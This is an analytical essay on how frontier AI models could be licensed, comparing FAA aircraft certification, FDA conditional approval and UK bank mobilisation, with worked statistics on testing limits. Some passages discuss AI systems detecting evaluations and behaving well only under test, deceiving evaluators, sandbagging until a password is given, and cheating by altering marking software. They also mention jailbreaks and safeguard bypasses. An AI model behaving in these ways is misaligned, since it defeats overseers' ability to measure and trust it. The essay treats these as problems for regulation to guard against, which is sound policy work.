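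If courts did treat the release of a model as speech, the burden of proof could decide whether the law survived. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films because it did not require the censor to decide quickly, or to go to court and prove its case there before banning a film. Anthropic's draft follows much the same pattern as the Court's requirements, but under the Romney bill officials could ban a model themselves, and the developer would have to appeal to the Commerce Secretary. The Court has since allowed looser procedures for permits that do not depend on what people want to say, such as permits for events in a Chicago park, so a licence based only on a model's ability to carry out attacks might not need the *Freedman* safeguards.

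## What evidence an applicant would have to submit

A licensing law can specify who decides on a model and by what date, but that person still needs evidence. American aircraft makers know in great detail what they must prove before a new design carries passengers, and *Certified Safe* adapts the procedure they follow to frontier models. That procedure failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX.

### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

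The FAA approves a new aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. The agency and the manufacturer first agree on the certification basis, a list of the requirements that design must meet. Under the federal regulation *§ 21.17 Designation of applicable regulations* (eCFR), the list normally consists of the rules in force on the day the manufacturer applies, so the manufacturer rarely has to redesign an aircraft because the rules changed during the project.

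The requirements are specific enough to test. *Certified Safe* quotes one that requires emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Under another, a twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet above the runway.

If an aircraft has a "novel or unusual design feature" that existing rules do not cover adequately, the FAA adds special conditions. The Code of Federal Regulations requires these to provide the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. The Airbus A380 had 32 special conditions, including one for the stairs between its decks.

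The manufacturer then writes a certification plan that matches each requirement with a test, an inspection or an argument from other evidence. For common requirements, the FAA publishes circulars that describe acceptable methods. The manufacturer carries out the plan, and the FAA checks the results and has its own pilots fly the aircraft to verify the flight data. Even if the aircraft meets every listed requirement, the Code of Federal Regulations also requires the FAA to find that no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe.

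The FAA delegates some of this certification work to manufacturers under a programme that Congress required, as Good Morning America explains. The manufacturers' engineers know the aircraft best, and the FAA would need a much larger staff to replace them. But these engineers work for the regulator and the applicant at the same time.

### The 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of an aircraft it had approved in 1967. The new model's larger engines affected its handling, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. One faulty sensor could set it off. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines one crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

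The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months. Its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blames faulty technical assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, but Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, replied that the aircraft "was compliant and not safe, and people died".

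Special conditions are useful only if the regulator learns what is new. House investigators found that Boeing had not classified MCAS as critical to safety and had played down its novelty to avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training, according to Good Morning America. Boeing had also persuaded the FAA in 2014 to exempt the 737 MAX from one item in its certification basis. When the agency's own specialists objected, its managers overruled them "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that the committee's five main causes included conflicts of interest among Boeing staff who represented the FAA and Boeing's influence over the agency.

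Democratic staff wrote the committee's report. Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, denied that the system was broken but accepted that it could improve. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States.

AI developers also tend to present a new model as an improved version of the last one. A regulator that let the developer decide which abilities were new could make the same mistake as the FAA. A regulator could safely delegate many of the tests, but its own staff would need to decide which abilities were new, and managers who overruled them should have to record why.

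### From monitored training to a decision

*Certified Safe* imagines a "Federal AI Administration" within the Energy Department. A developer planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would consult the agency informally, then apply for permission to train. A board of officials and independent specialists would follow the model from this application to the final decision.

The developer would have to predict how well the model would perform at several points during training, and how far the results might differ from the prediction. The board would use these forecasts to set the precautions. A developer that overestimated the model's performance would pay for unnecessary security, but underestimating it would risk an interruption to training. The board could stop the run if the model matched the best existing ones after a third of its training and seemed likely to improve a lot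 more.

During training, officials would write the certification basis and the developer would plan its experiments. Training usually takes months, so doing this work then would shorten the wait afterwards. Each requirement should be specific and have a reliable test, and the whole list should cover every serious danger. Those aims conflict, because a requirement like "The model must not help criminals" covers a great deal but nobody can test it as written, while "The model must fail these 50 hacking tasks" is easy to test but doesn't cover any other hacking task.

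After training, the developer would run the experiments under conditions meant to bring out the model's worst behaviour, with any software tools that customers might have. Officials would have full access to the model, including its weights, and could repeat a sample of the experiments without announcing which ones. If the model failed a requirement, the developer could offer more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask to release it for a narrower use. For instance, a model that failed because it could hack into company networks might still qualify for use by a few security firms.

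*Certified Safe* grades the obstacles to its proposal as shallow, blurry or deep, and considers three of them deep: preventing the secret use of unapproved models, writing a complete list of requirements, and proving that a model meets them. The proposed procedure is sensible, but the last two tasks are the core of type certification, and neither works yet.

### Carpenter and Ezell's doubts

Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell raised similar problems in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argue, in a passage that *Certified Safe* quotes, that approval regulation operates in a "world of large samples and well-defined risks" that does not match AI. The FDA can count heart attacks among thousands of patients and compare the number with a century of experience. Nobody has comparable data on how often a new model helps someone attack a power station.

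*Certified Safe* warns of what it calls the Lucretius problem, the assumption that future disasters will be no worse than past ones. Aviation rules grew out of decades of accidents. A list of AI requirements based on known incidents could easily omit the harm that matters most.

Another doubt is that there might be too many developers for a regulator to manage. *Certified Safe* treats this as a minor problem because training a frontier model costs so much. But it also projects that the cost of matching a model at its threshold would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. If that is roughly right, the regulator will either have many applicants or have to let capable models through without review.

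Carpenter and Ezell do see one advantage for the regulator. Drug companies depend on a steady supply of new approvals, so even profitable ones have good reason to behave well towards the FDA, and frontier developers replace their models even faster.

Their statistical objection is strongest for rare disasters. It is weaker for abilities, because testers can set a model the same hacking task a thousand times and count how often it succeeds. This measures the ability well, but officials still have to judge how likely it is to lead to harm.

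### A model application

Suppose a developer wants to offer a new model to the public over the internet while keeping its weights private, and suspects the model is good at cyberattacks. The developer's application might contain the following.

| Part | What the developer submits | What may still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Results with the safeguards off and the best available tools, including every failed or abandoned run | What the model could do with better tools or more time |
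| Safeguard tests | Results of outsiders' attempts to misuse the version intended for release, and the share of harmless requests it blocks | Attacks that nobody has tried |
| Security of the weights | Where every copy is, who can reach it, and whether hired intruders managed to steal it | Whether the protection would stop a foreign intelligence service |
| Incident plan | Who can switch the model off, how quickly, and what the developer must report | Whether anyone would notice the misuse |
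| Safety case | An argument that connects all this evidence to the claim that release is acceptable | Threats missing from the argument |

Testers need to try the model with its safeguards off, because refusals hide what it can do, and with them on, to find out what the public could get from it. The application should also cover the security of the model's weights, because anyone who stole them could run the model without safeguards. *Certified Safe* suggests rating data centres by the strongest attacker they could resist, so a more capable model would need a better-protected data centre.

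The incident plan could follow aviation's example. The eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* requires manufacturers to report certain failures, such as engine failures and some fires, within 24 hours of determining that one has occurred. A similar list for AI could include theft of the weights, a serious breach of the safeguards and an attempt by the model to reach computers it had no permission to use. A fixed list would make it harder for the developer to dismiss an embarrassing event as unimportant.

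Most large developers already publish a safety framework, which describes how they intend to manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. Seven scored zero on internal audit.

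These scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less than it has promised. They still suggest that developers' existing frameworks would not be adequate as applications. A regulator could not check a promise to pause "as appropriate", for example. But Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company which adopted the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would score 54%, so developers could fill many of the gaps with commitments their rivals have already made.

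### One claim, from threat to doubt

A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that evidence can support. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top and test results at the bottom. For frontier models, Stelling and colleagues distinguish arguments that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, and that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

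An applicant might claim, for example, that a small criminal group with ordinary computing skills could not use the model to shut down a regional electricity company. The numbers that follow are invented.

The developer first tries to show that the model lacks the ability. Testers remove the safeguards, give the model standard security software and ask it to take over a simulated company network. It succeeds in 10 of 50 attempts, so this argument fails.

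The developer now has to rely on its safeguards. It hires 20 skilled outsiders, who each spend 100 hours trying to get the public version to complete the same attack. None succeeds. In a separate exercise, staff who monitor the service spot nine out of ten simulated criminal campaigns within a day.

This evidence is useful, but it supports a narrower claim than the one the developer started with. It shows that 20 people failed in 2,000 hours, and it is uncertain how closely the test conditions resembled the threat. A real group might work for longer than 100 hours or use a second model for part of the job. The staff also missed one campaign in ten. The simulation could instead make the model look too dangerous, if a real electricity company had alert defenders and the test network had none. A regulator might accept the evidence for customers whose identity the developer had checked, but not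 for anonymous ones.

Combining many such claims increases the doubt. *Certified Safe* describes a proposal to give each claim a probability and combine them. Ten independent claims at 99.7% each give 97% for the whole case. But if one weakness could defeat several safeguards at once, multiplying their failure probabilities would make the combination look far more reliable than it is.

### Why a one-in-a-million claim takes three million trials

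Suppose a regulator wants to know how often a model gives dangerous help, and testers run *n* independent trials without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The upper limit on *p*, with 95% confidence, is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

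For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. To show that a model fails less than once in a million trials, testers therefore need about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 1.2 a second for 30 days. A single failure raises the number needed to about 4.7 million. The same arithmetic limits what California can learn from test miles.

A developer could run 3 million trials fairly easily if each were a short question, but doing so would be much harder if each were a simulated cyberattack lasting ten hours. Those simulations would take 30 million hours in total, so finishing them in 30 days would require running about 42,000 at once.

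Each trial also has to be marked as a failure or not, and software would do most of this marking. If it missed half the dangerous answers, the limit would double to 6/*n*. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a thousand, people would have to examine 3,000 false alarms.

### Attackers do not take random samples

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Test writers often break the first assumption unintentionally. If they reword each of 1,000 ideas 3,000 times, they have 3 million questions but perhaps little more evidence than 1,000 independent questions would give. The upper limit would then be closer to 0.3% than to one in a million.

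Attackers also make the second assumption false. They search for dangerous answers and learn from each refusal, whereas ordinary users find such answers by chance. If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each attempt, even someone who tried at random and learned nothing would have a 63% chance of causing it at least once in a million attempts. Once an attacker finds a method that works, other people can copy it, and the failure rate for that method may be close to 100%.

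Amazon's researchers found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards after other testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break them. Asking a larger number of random questions would have been a poor way to find that bypass.

Effort is a better measure of resistance to deliberate attacks. The application could report how many people tried, how skilled they were, what access they had and how long they took. A regulator could then compare models, since one that resisted a strong team for 2,000 hours is harder to misuse than one that failed in an afternoon. But the regulator could not convert the result into a failure rate for the public release, because nobody knows how many attackers there will be or what they will think of.

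### What statistical certification can do for narrower systems

Statistical testing is more promising for a system with one task and no intelligent opponent. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority first set an acceptable failure rate and the conditions in which the system must work. For a car's automatic brakes, these might include sun glare and a scratched camera lens. Software then tests whether the system meets the target.

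The software takes a picture that the system recognises correctly, such as one of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records how confident the system is in the most likely wrong answer. It then fits a bell curve to these scores to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, and averages the estimates over many pictures. An examiner needs only the system's outputs, so an outside body could repeat the test without access to the weights.

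Researchers have compared the method with exact calculations on networks of 300 artificial neurons that help aircraft avoid collisions. The estimates came within 1% of the right answer in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. Levy and Perl turn the method into a public pass mark that someone else can check, which many AI rules lack.

Their braking example sets a much harder target of one failure in a billion hours, but they present it only as an illustration and do not certify a real system. They propose to limit the error in the average with Hoeffding's inequality. At 99% confidence, this formula requires about 23,000 pictures to establish a failure rate of one in a hundred, even if every picture gets a perfect score. For one in a billion, it requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures, which would take about 73,000 years at a million pictures a second. The comparison with exact results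 does not help much at this level either, because an estimate can be within 1% and still be far too rough to confirm a rate of one in a billion.

Levy and Perl also say that their method does not cover deliberate attacks and that the bell curve often fits badly when the test adds typing errors to text. They leave the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem. Their approach could suit a camera or a medical scanner with a modest failure target, but it could not supply the main evidence for approving a chatbot.

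### Do the tests measure what they claim to?

More trials do not help if the test measures the wrong thing. Levy and Perl cite experiments in which small changes to the format of a harmful request, with no change in meaning, made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. A model could therefore pass or fail because of how the questions were formatted.

The problem is worse if a model can detect when it is being tested. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. An AI model might learn to do something similar without anyone at the company intending it. *Certified Safe* cites experiments in which chatbots deceived evaluators, and others in which researchers trained a model to imitate a weaker one until it received a password. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, 3 million clean trials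 are no evidence of how it will behave in use.

Testers can make their tasks look more like ordinary work, train a copy of the model to perform as well as possible on the ability they want to measure, or look for signs inside the model that it has recognised the test. Each method makes a hidden ability more likely to show up, but none proves that the model has no hidden abilities, and most require more access than a customer has.

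Cheating, by contrast, can inflate a score. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 tasks, but in 25 of those it altered the marking software or copied an answer left in its files. It scores 60% if the cheated tasks count as successes and 35% if they count as failures. A law that required approval for any model scoring above 50% would cover this one only if the cheated tasks counted as successes, so the law or the certification basis would have to specify how to score them.

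The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines some frontier models before release, already has to allow for models that might recognise a test or cheat on it.

### Who should run the tests

An accredited laboratory can certify a Wi-Fi router because the test is routine. Testing a frontier model is closer to research, and the people best able to do it often have the most to gain from the result.

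| Tester | Access | Independence | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete, including training records | Weak, because it profits from approval | Strongest on its own model, weaker on weapons and critical infrastructure |
| A government body | Whatever the law requires or the developer allows | No commercial interest, but exposed to political pressure | Knows about secret threats, but finds it hard to recruit AI specialists |
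| An accredited private firm | Whatever the law or contract provides | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Varies, but a firm can specialise in attacking safeguards |

A regulator would have difficulty recruiting AI experts. The FAA has more than 1,400 people in its aircraft certification service, while a 2020 study cited by *Certified Safe* found that only about 5% of people with AI doctorates worked in government. But a regulator would gain a kind of expertise that no developer has, because it would see the results for every company's models and could build a private collection of tests.

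The three kinds of tester are more useful together. The developer could run most of the experiments, since it has the computers and knows the model. A private firm could try to break the safeguards, and the regulator would choose the firm while the developer paid it a fixed fee. Government specialists could run the tests that involve classified information and repeat a secret sample of the developer's experiments.

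Repeating even a small sample of the experiments would deter fraud. If a developer submitted 200 results and had falsified 10, a regulator that repeated 20 at random would have about a two-in-three chance of picking at least one false result. It would still have to recognise the discrepancy, which is harder when honest results also vary from run to run. A sample can check only the submitted experiments, so the regulator's staff would also need time to try things that the developer had not thought of or had preferred not to test.

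### Why a failure is more informative than a pass

Tests of what a model can do give a regulator much better grounds for refusing it than for calling it safe. If officials watch a model break into a simulated bank, they know it can do so, and they can ask for the test to be repeated. If the model fails, they know only that it failed with the tools, time and people used in that test.

Suppose 20 out of 100 models are dangerous. A set of tests correctly flags 14 of them and wrongly flags 4 of the 80 harmless ones. Of the 18 models that fail, 14 are dangerous, or 78%. Of the 82 that pass, 6 are dangerous, or about 7%. Approving only the models that pass therefore lowers the chance that an approved model is dangerous from 20% to about 7%. That is well worth doing if the danger is fraud, but 7% is still far too high if the danger is an epidemic.

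Nobody knows the true figures for frontier models, because nobody has independently counted the dangerous models that passed. With today's tests, an honest certificate would list the attacks testers tried, how long they spent and what access they had, without calling the model safe.

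## Conditional approval, staged release and later changes

When tests cannot settle whether a model is safe, a regulator can approve it for limited use and decide later whether to allow more. American drug regulators approve some medicines on early evidence and require another trial afterwards. British regulators authorise some banks that are still building their computer systems, but cap the deposits those banks can hold.

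### Drugs approved on early evidence

Suppose a new drug shrinks tumours in most patients, but it could take years to find out whether they also live longer. Under accelerated approval, which began in 1992, the FDA can approve the drug based on the shrinkage and require the manufacturer to run a confirmatory trial. The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* calls the early measure a surrogate endpoint, which must be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit".

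Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, followed 167 uses of cancer drugs to which the FDA gave accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 102 (61%) had been converted to regular approval, 31 (19%) had been withdrawn and 34 (20%) were still waiting. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) covers 161 American approvals based on trials with no comparison group. By August 2025 the FDA had converted only 44% of these, and 42% were still waiting. The conversion rate is lower partly because this count includes drugs approved as recently as 2025.

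Regular approval does not always mean that a drug helps patients live longer, because many confirmatory trials also measure something other than survival. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) examined 90 cancer drug uses approved between 2012 and 2020. They used insurance claims to estimate how many patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, received each drug during early access, and combined these estimates with survival results from the trials. Of about 179,000 patients, 80% received drugs for uses that the FDA later converted to regular approval, but only 45% received drugs shown to extend life. About 30,000 received drugs for uses later withdrawn.

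Early access still added an estimated 76,000 years of life, at an extra cost to Medicare of about $263,000 for each year gained. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of the gain. The estimates are rough because the researchers had to extrapolate from one insurer's claims. But they suggest that requiring survival data for every drug would have spared many patients a useless treatment, and that a smaller group would have lost years of life.

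The checks that follow approval are slow. According to Tibau and colleagues, the median time from approval to withdrawal was 3.8 years if the confirmatory trial had begun when the FDA approved the drug, and 7.3 years if it had not. There were only 31 withdrawals, so chance may explain part of the gap. Congress tightened the rules in 2022, as FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025) explains. The FDA can now require the confirmatory trial to be under way before approval. If it requires a trial, it must set the conditions by the day of approval, and under the U.S. Code the manufacturer must report on progress within 180 days.

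In a survey reported in *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, patients were most willing to accept this uncertainty when no other treatment existed and least willing when similar drugs were already available. By the same reasoning, early access is easier to justify for an AI model that can repair software flaws no approved model can find than for one that only matches its competitors.

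### Banks with a £50,000 limit

In the United Kingdom, a new bank can choose to spend up to a year in "mobilisation". According to the Bank of England, the bank is fully authorised during this time but can hold no more than £50,000 in total deposits, or £5,000 each from ten customers.

The bank must have a complete business plan, enough capital for the period and the core of its board before it enters mobilisation. Its computer systems can still be in outline when it enters, but they must be finished and tested before it leaves. During mobilisation, it sends the regulators progress reports and its monthly board papers. It must apply to remove the limit at least three months before the year ends. If it does not finish in time, the regulators may take away its authorisation.

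Authorisation helps the bank raise money, recruit staff and sign contracts with suppliers. Western Wireless lacked that assurance in South Dakota. In Griffin's *What does authorised with restrictions mean?*, one British bank says it used mobilisation to test its products and to connect to other systems, which it could not connect to before authorisation. The regulators lifted its restrictions in February 2024.

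A bank with ten customers produces almost no record of how it treats them. The regulators learn mainly from the finished systems and how well the bank keeps to its plan. Accelerated approval has the opposite weakness, because it does not limit how many patients can take a drug before the confirmatory trial ends.

A drug company keeps selling while its trial runs late, but a bank can do little business until it satisfies the regulators. A licence for an AI model should follow the banking example and keep the restrictions in place until the developer produces the missing evidence.

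### When is a limited first stage worth it?

Suppose a regulator believes that a new model has a 0.9 probability of being good, which would bring a benefit of 10, and a 0.1 probability of being bad, which would cause a harm of 200. The numbers are invented, and the units could be billions of dollars. The expected value of releasing the model to everyone is:

(0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 200) = −11

Refusing it is worth 0, so if these are the only choices, the regulator should refuse.

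Now add a first stage that involves 5% of the full exposure and catches 80% of bad models, which the regulator then stops. A bad model that is caught does 5% of the harm, or 10. A bad model that gets through does the full 200. If good models still deliver their whole benefit, the expected value is:

(0.9 × 10) − 0.1 × [(0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 200)] = 4.2

If the first stage catches more than about 58% of bad models, it makes the model worth trying. If the stage wrongly stopped one good model in ten, the value would fall to about 3.3.

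But if all the harm can occur in the first stage, detection comes too late and the value returns to −11. With 80% detection, staged release is better than refusal only if less than about 31% of the harm can happen before the regulator acts.

Staged release helps only when harm grows with the number of users and someone can notice it in time. Bad tax advice meets both conditions, because a thousand users would lose less money than a million users would, and some of them will complain. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, staging doesn't work, because one user could be enough and the misuse might go unnoticed until the attack.

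A laboratory test that caught the same 80% of bad models before anyone used them would be worth 5, slightly more than the first stage. A regulator should therefore use limited release to look for problems that a laboratory cannot reproduce, and do as much of the other testing as possible beforehand.

A regulator that wants to learn about rare faults in the first stage also has to expose more people to them. If a fault harms one user in 10,000 each month, a first stage with 1,000 users has only about a 10% chance of producing at least one case in a month. With 30,000 users, the chance is 95%.

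Choosing trustworthy users reduces the harm in the first stage, but it also reduces what the regulator can learn about misuse. A bank's security team will not use a model to steal from other banks, so the regulator can infer little about what criminals would do from a month in which the team uses it without incident. The regulator could ask the team to spend part of the month trying to misuse the model.

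Staged releases are also limited by how long they last. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for its flagship model of September 2026, describes a release that began with some organisations and was to reach all paying ChatGPT users over the following days. A few days of use can reveal a crash or an easy jailbreak, but a criminal group might need weeks to plan an attack. GPT-5.6's first partners had it for 13 days before the public did, which is still short if an attack takes weeks to plan.

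### Conditions a model licence could carry

The table gives examples of conditions for a model that its developer runs on its own servers.

| Condition | Example | How a regulator could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named users | Only 200 listed hospitals and security firms | Compare the list with access records | Someone can steal or share an account |
| Blocked functions | The service refuses to write code that exploits software flaws | Send test requests to the live service | Jailbreaks, and refusal of harmless work |
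| Monitoring | Staff examine suspicious use within a day | Stage a simulated attack without warning | Some customers need their data kept private |
| Incident reports | The developer reports stolen weights within 24 hours | Compare reports with complaints and outside research | The developer may not notice the theft |
| Expiry | Permission ends after six months unless renewed | Check the date | Customers may lose a service they need |
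| Duty to withdraw | The developer can switch the model off within four hours | Require a drill | An order cannot reach copies of the weights |

Some of these conditions support each other. Limiting access to named users is of little use if nobody monitors their accounts, and monitoring helps little if the developer cannot block the misuse it finds.

The licence should also state what evidence would lift each restriction, just as the FDA must set the terms of a confirmatory trial by the day it approves the drug. For example, the developer could open the service to unnamed users after 90 days if its staff caught at least 95 of 100 simulated attacks. Without such a target, officials could keep extending the restriction and the developer could not plan.

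An expiry date prevents a temporary permission from becoming permanent through lack of review. But it would also let a slow regulator end a licence by doing nothing. A fair rule would keep the existing permission and its restrictions in force until the regulator answered, provided the developer had applied for renewal on time.

### A digital certificate for each use

*AI Deployment Authorisation* combines many of these conditions in a machine-readable certificate. Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. The application describes the model, its data, its purpose, the actions it can take, who supervises it and how staff can stop it.

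The system then receives a score from 0 to 100 for each of five qualities: risk, alignment with human goals and rules, externality (its effects on third parties), control and auditability. Every score must reach a threshold that the authorities set for that country and kind of use, so high accuracy cannot make up for a missing off switch. Where safety is at stake, the lower end of the score's margin of error must also reach the threshold, so a control score of 85, give or take 8, would fail a threshold of 80.

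The authorities can approve the use, approve it with conditions or deny it. The certificate records the permitted use, any conditions, the expiry date, whether the certificate is still valid and a digital fingerprint of the evidence. A hospital or an insurer could look up the certificate before switching the system on and see whether the authorities had suspended it. This public record is the most useful part of the design, and a regulator could adopt it without the scores.

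The scoring has basic problems. The paper defines "risk" as the probability and severity of harm, and "externality" as the size of the effects on third parties, but requires both scores to be high. As written, the rule favours the most harmful systems. This is probably a mistake, since reversing the two scales would fix it and the paper elsewhere treats a falling risk score as a bad sign. But the paper reports no trial on a real system, which would have exposed the problem. It also does not provide the standard tests that would produce the scores, or explain how low a score can fall before conditional approval becomes a denial.

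The paper overstates what digital fingerprints can do. They can show that someone altered a safety report after submitting it, but not that the report was false from the start, so an inspector still has to repeat the tests.

It also relies on insurers to enforce the system by refusing to cover uncertified uses. This could work for a hospital, which needs insurance and faces claims of a size insurers understand. It would work less well for a developer rich enough to pay its own claims, or for a disaster that costs more than any policy covers. An insurer that can lose at most $1 billion has little financial reason to distinguish a $2 billion disaster from a $200 billion one.

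Certifying each use would work better for the hospital than for the general model it relies on. A developer with 50,000 business customers might need thousands of certificates, and a criminal using the same model to attack a power company would not apply for one. A regulator could instead approve the model for general release and require separate certificates only for sensitive uses.

### One model, two scores

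GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 computer games show why a certificate needs to cover more than the model. The research group ARC Prize designed the games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by exploring. Humans can solve all of the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one software set-up and 99.9% with another. In the standard set-up, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other set-up uses features designed by OpenAI that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations so that it can keep using earlier work.

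The gap remains when reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works on a problem before it acts, is the same. The two best scores came from different settings, but at the highest setting Astra still scored 62.7% and 98.6%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's set-up even with reasoning effort set to "none".

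If a law required approval for any model that scored above 80%, Astra would need approval after the run in which it scored 99.9% but not after the one in which it scored 62.7%. A limit on spending would not solve the problem, because the higher-scoring run cost less, about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

Other tests may be less sensitive to the software around the model. These games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike an attack on a real company, and players do better if they remember what they have tried. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a jump like Astra's for GPT-5.6 Sol after the company let the model retain its reasoning and condense long conversations. Developers also change this software routinely. For example, OpenAI updated the software that runs its Codex coding agent when it launched Astra.

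A certificate should therefore identify the weights, the standing instructions, the tools, how the system stores earlier work, the longest permitted run and the safeguards. Customers can still write their own software around a model they reach over the internet, which is another reason to test it with the best available tools.

### Which changes should reopen approval?

A developer may change its service every week, so a full review of every change would either overwhelm the regulator or stop useful repairs. Four kinds of change deserve attention because each can make the original tests a poor guide:

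- **Further training** can add abilities or wear away the model's habit of refusing dangerous requests. The developer should repeat a fixed set of tests after any training, and seek a new review if the results fall outside the approved range.
- **New tools** can turn advice into action. A model that can only describe an attack becomes more dangerous when it can run programs and connect to other computers. When ARC Prize let Astra run code during the games, it wrote its own tools, including one for solving mazes, so approving the ability to write and run code means approving tools that nobody has seen.
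- **Longer running time** lets a model try more approaches and correct its mistakes. In the standard set-up, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the highest. The approval could cover runs of up to ten hours, for example, and require new tests before the developer allowed runs lasting a week.
- **Weaker safeguards** should reopen the approval even if the model is exactly the same. If the regulator accepted a model that could break into company networks only because a filter blocked such requests, then removing the filter takes away the reason for approving it.

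Changes in the world can also make old tests unreliable. If outside researchers publish a jailbreak that works on most models, the developer should have to test its model against it, even if the model hasn't changed.

The regulator should let developers strengthen safeguards immediately and report the change afterwards. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 blocked more harmless work, which inconvenienced customers, but that did not justify leaving a known weakness unfixed while officials reviewed the change.

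### Change plans agreed in advance

The FDA can approve some changes to an AI medical device in advance. The maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application for each one.

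Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding on brain scans, and expects to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. Its plan could require the new version to find at least 95% of the bleeds in 1,000 scans not used for training. If the new version passes, the company can release it. If the company later wanted the software to find tumours as well, it would probably need a new application, because the plan did not cover tumours. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application.

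The FDA first discussed the idea in 2019. According to Medtech Insight's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*, the number of devices with such plans rose sharply in 2024, mostly in radiology and cardiology. In both fields, the device has a defined job and doctors can check its answers against later scans or other tests. The rise shows that companies find the plans usable, but it doesn't show whether the updated devices are safer.

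General models are harder to cover because retraining can improve abilities that the developer did not mean to change. Retraining under a plan that promised "better programming" might also make the model better at hacking. The developer could not list every effect in advance, whereas the maker of the brain scanner software more or less can.

A change plan could still work for parts of the service. It might allow the developer to make the model faster, add a language or replace a filter if the new version passed agreed tests. It could also allow limited retraining if the model's scores on dangerous tasks did not rise by more than five percentage points.

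The plan would need to compare each version with the one the regulator approved, not with the last update. Otherwise, ten updates of four points each could raise the score by 40 points without breaking the limit. The regulator should also keep some of the tasks secret, as in the original review, and change them from time to time.

### Suspending or revoking an approval

A suspension stops use while the regulator investigates, and a revocation ends the permission. A regulator needs to be able to suspend a permission on limited evidence, because waiting for proof could let harm spread. Revocation can be slower and should require more evidence.

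American drug law makes a similar distinction. The Social Security Administration's text of *P.L. 75–717* (1938), which includes later amendments, lets the health secretary suspend a drug's approval immediately if the drug presents an imminent hazard to public health. The manufacturer then gets prompt notice and a chance at an expedited hearing. The secretary cannot delegate the decision, so a senior official is accountable for it.

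The U.S. Code also lets the FDA withdraw a drug's accelerated approval through a quicker procedure if the manufacturer does not pursue the confirmatory trial diligently, if the trial fails, if other evidence shows the drug has not been proved safe or effective, or if the manufacturer promotes the drug with false claims. Before withdrawing approval, the FDA must explain its reasons, offer a meeting and a written appeal, and invite public comments. A regulator of AI models could use similar grounds, such as a developer abandoning a promised test or misleading customers about safeguards.

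The FDA can also withdraw approval for one use of a cancer drug and leave the others in place. An AI regulator could try the same by ordering a developer to block cybersecurity work but leave translation available. This is less reliable for a model than for a drug, because the ability remains in the weights and a jailbreak may get around the block. If the danger were severe, the regulator might have to suspend the whole service.

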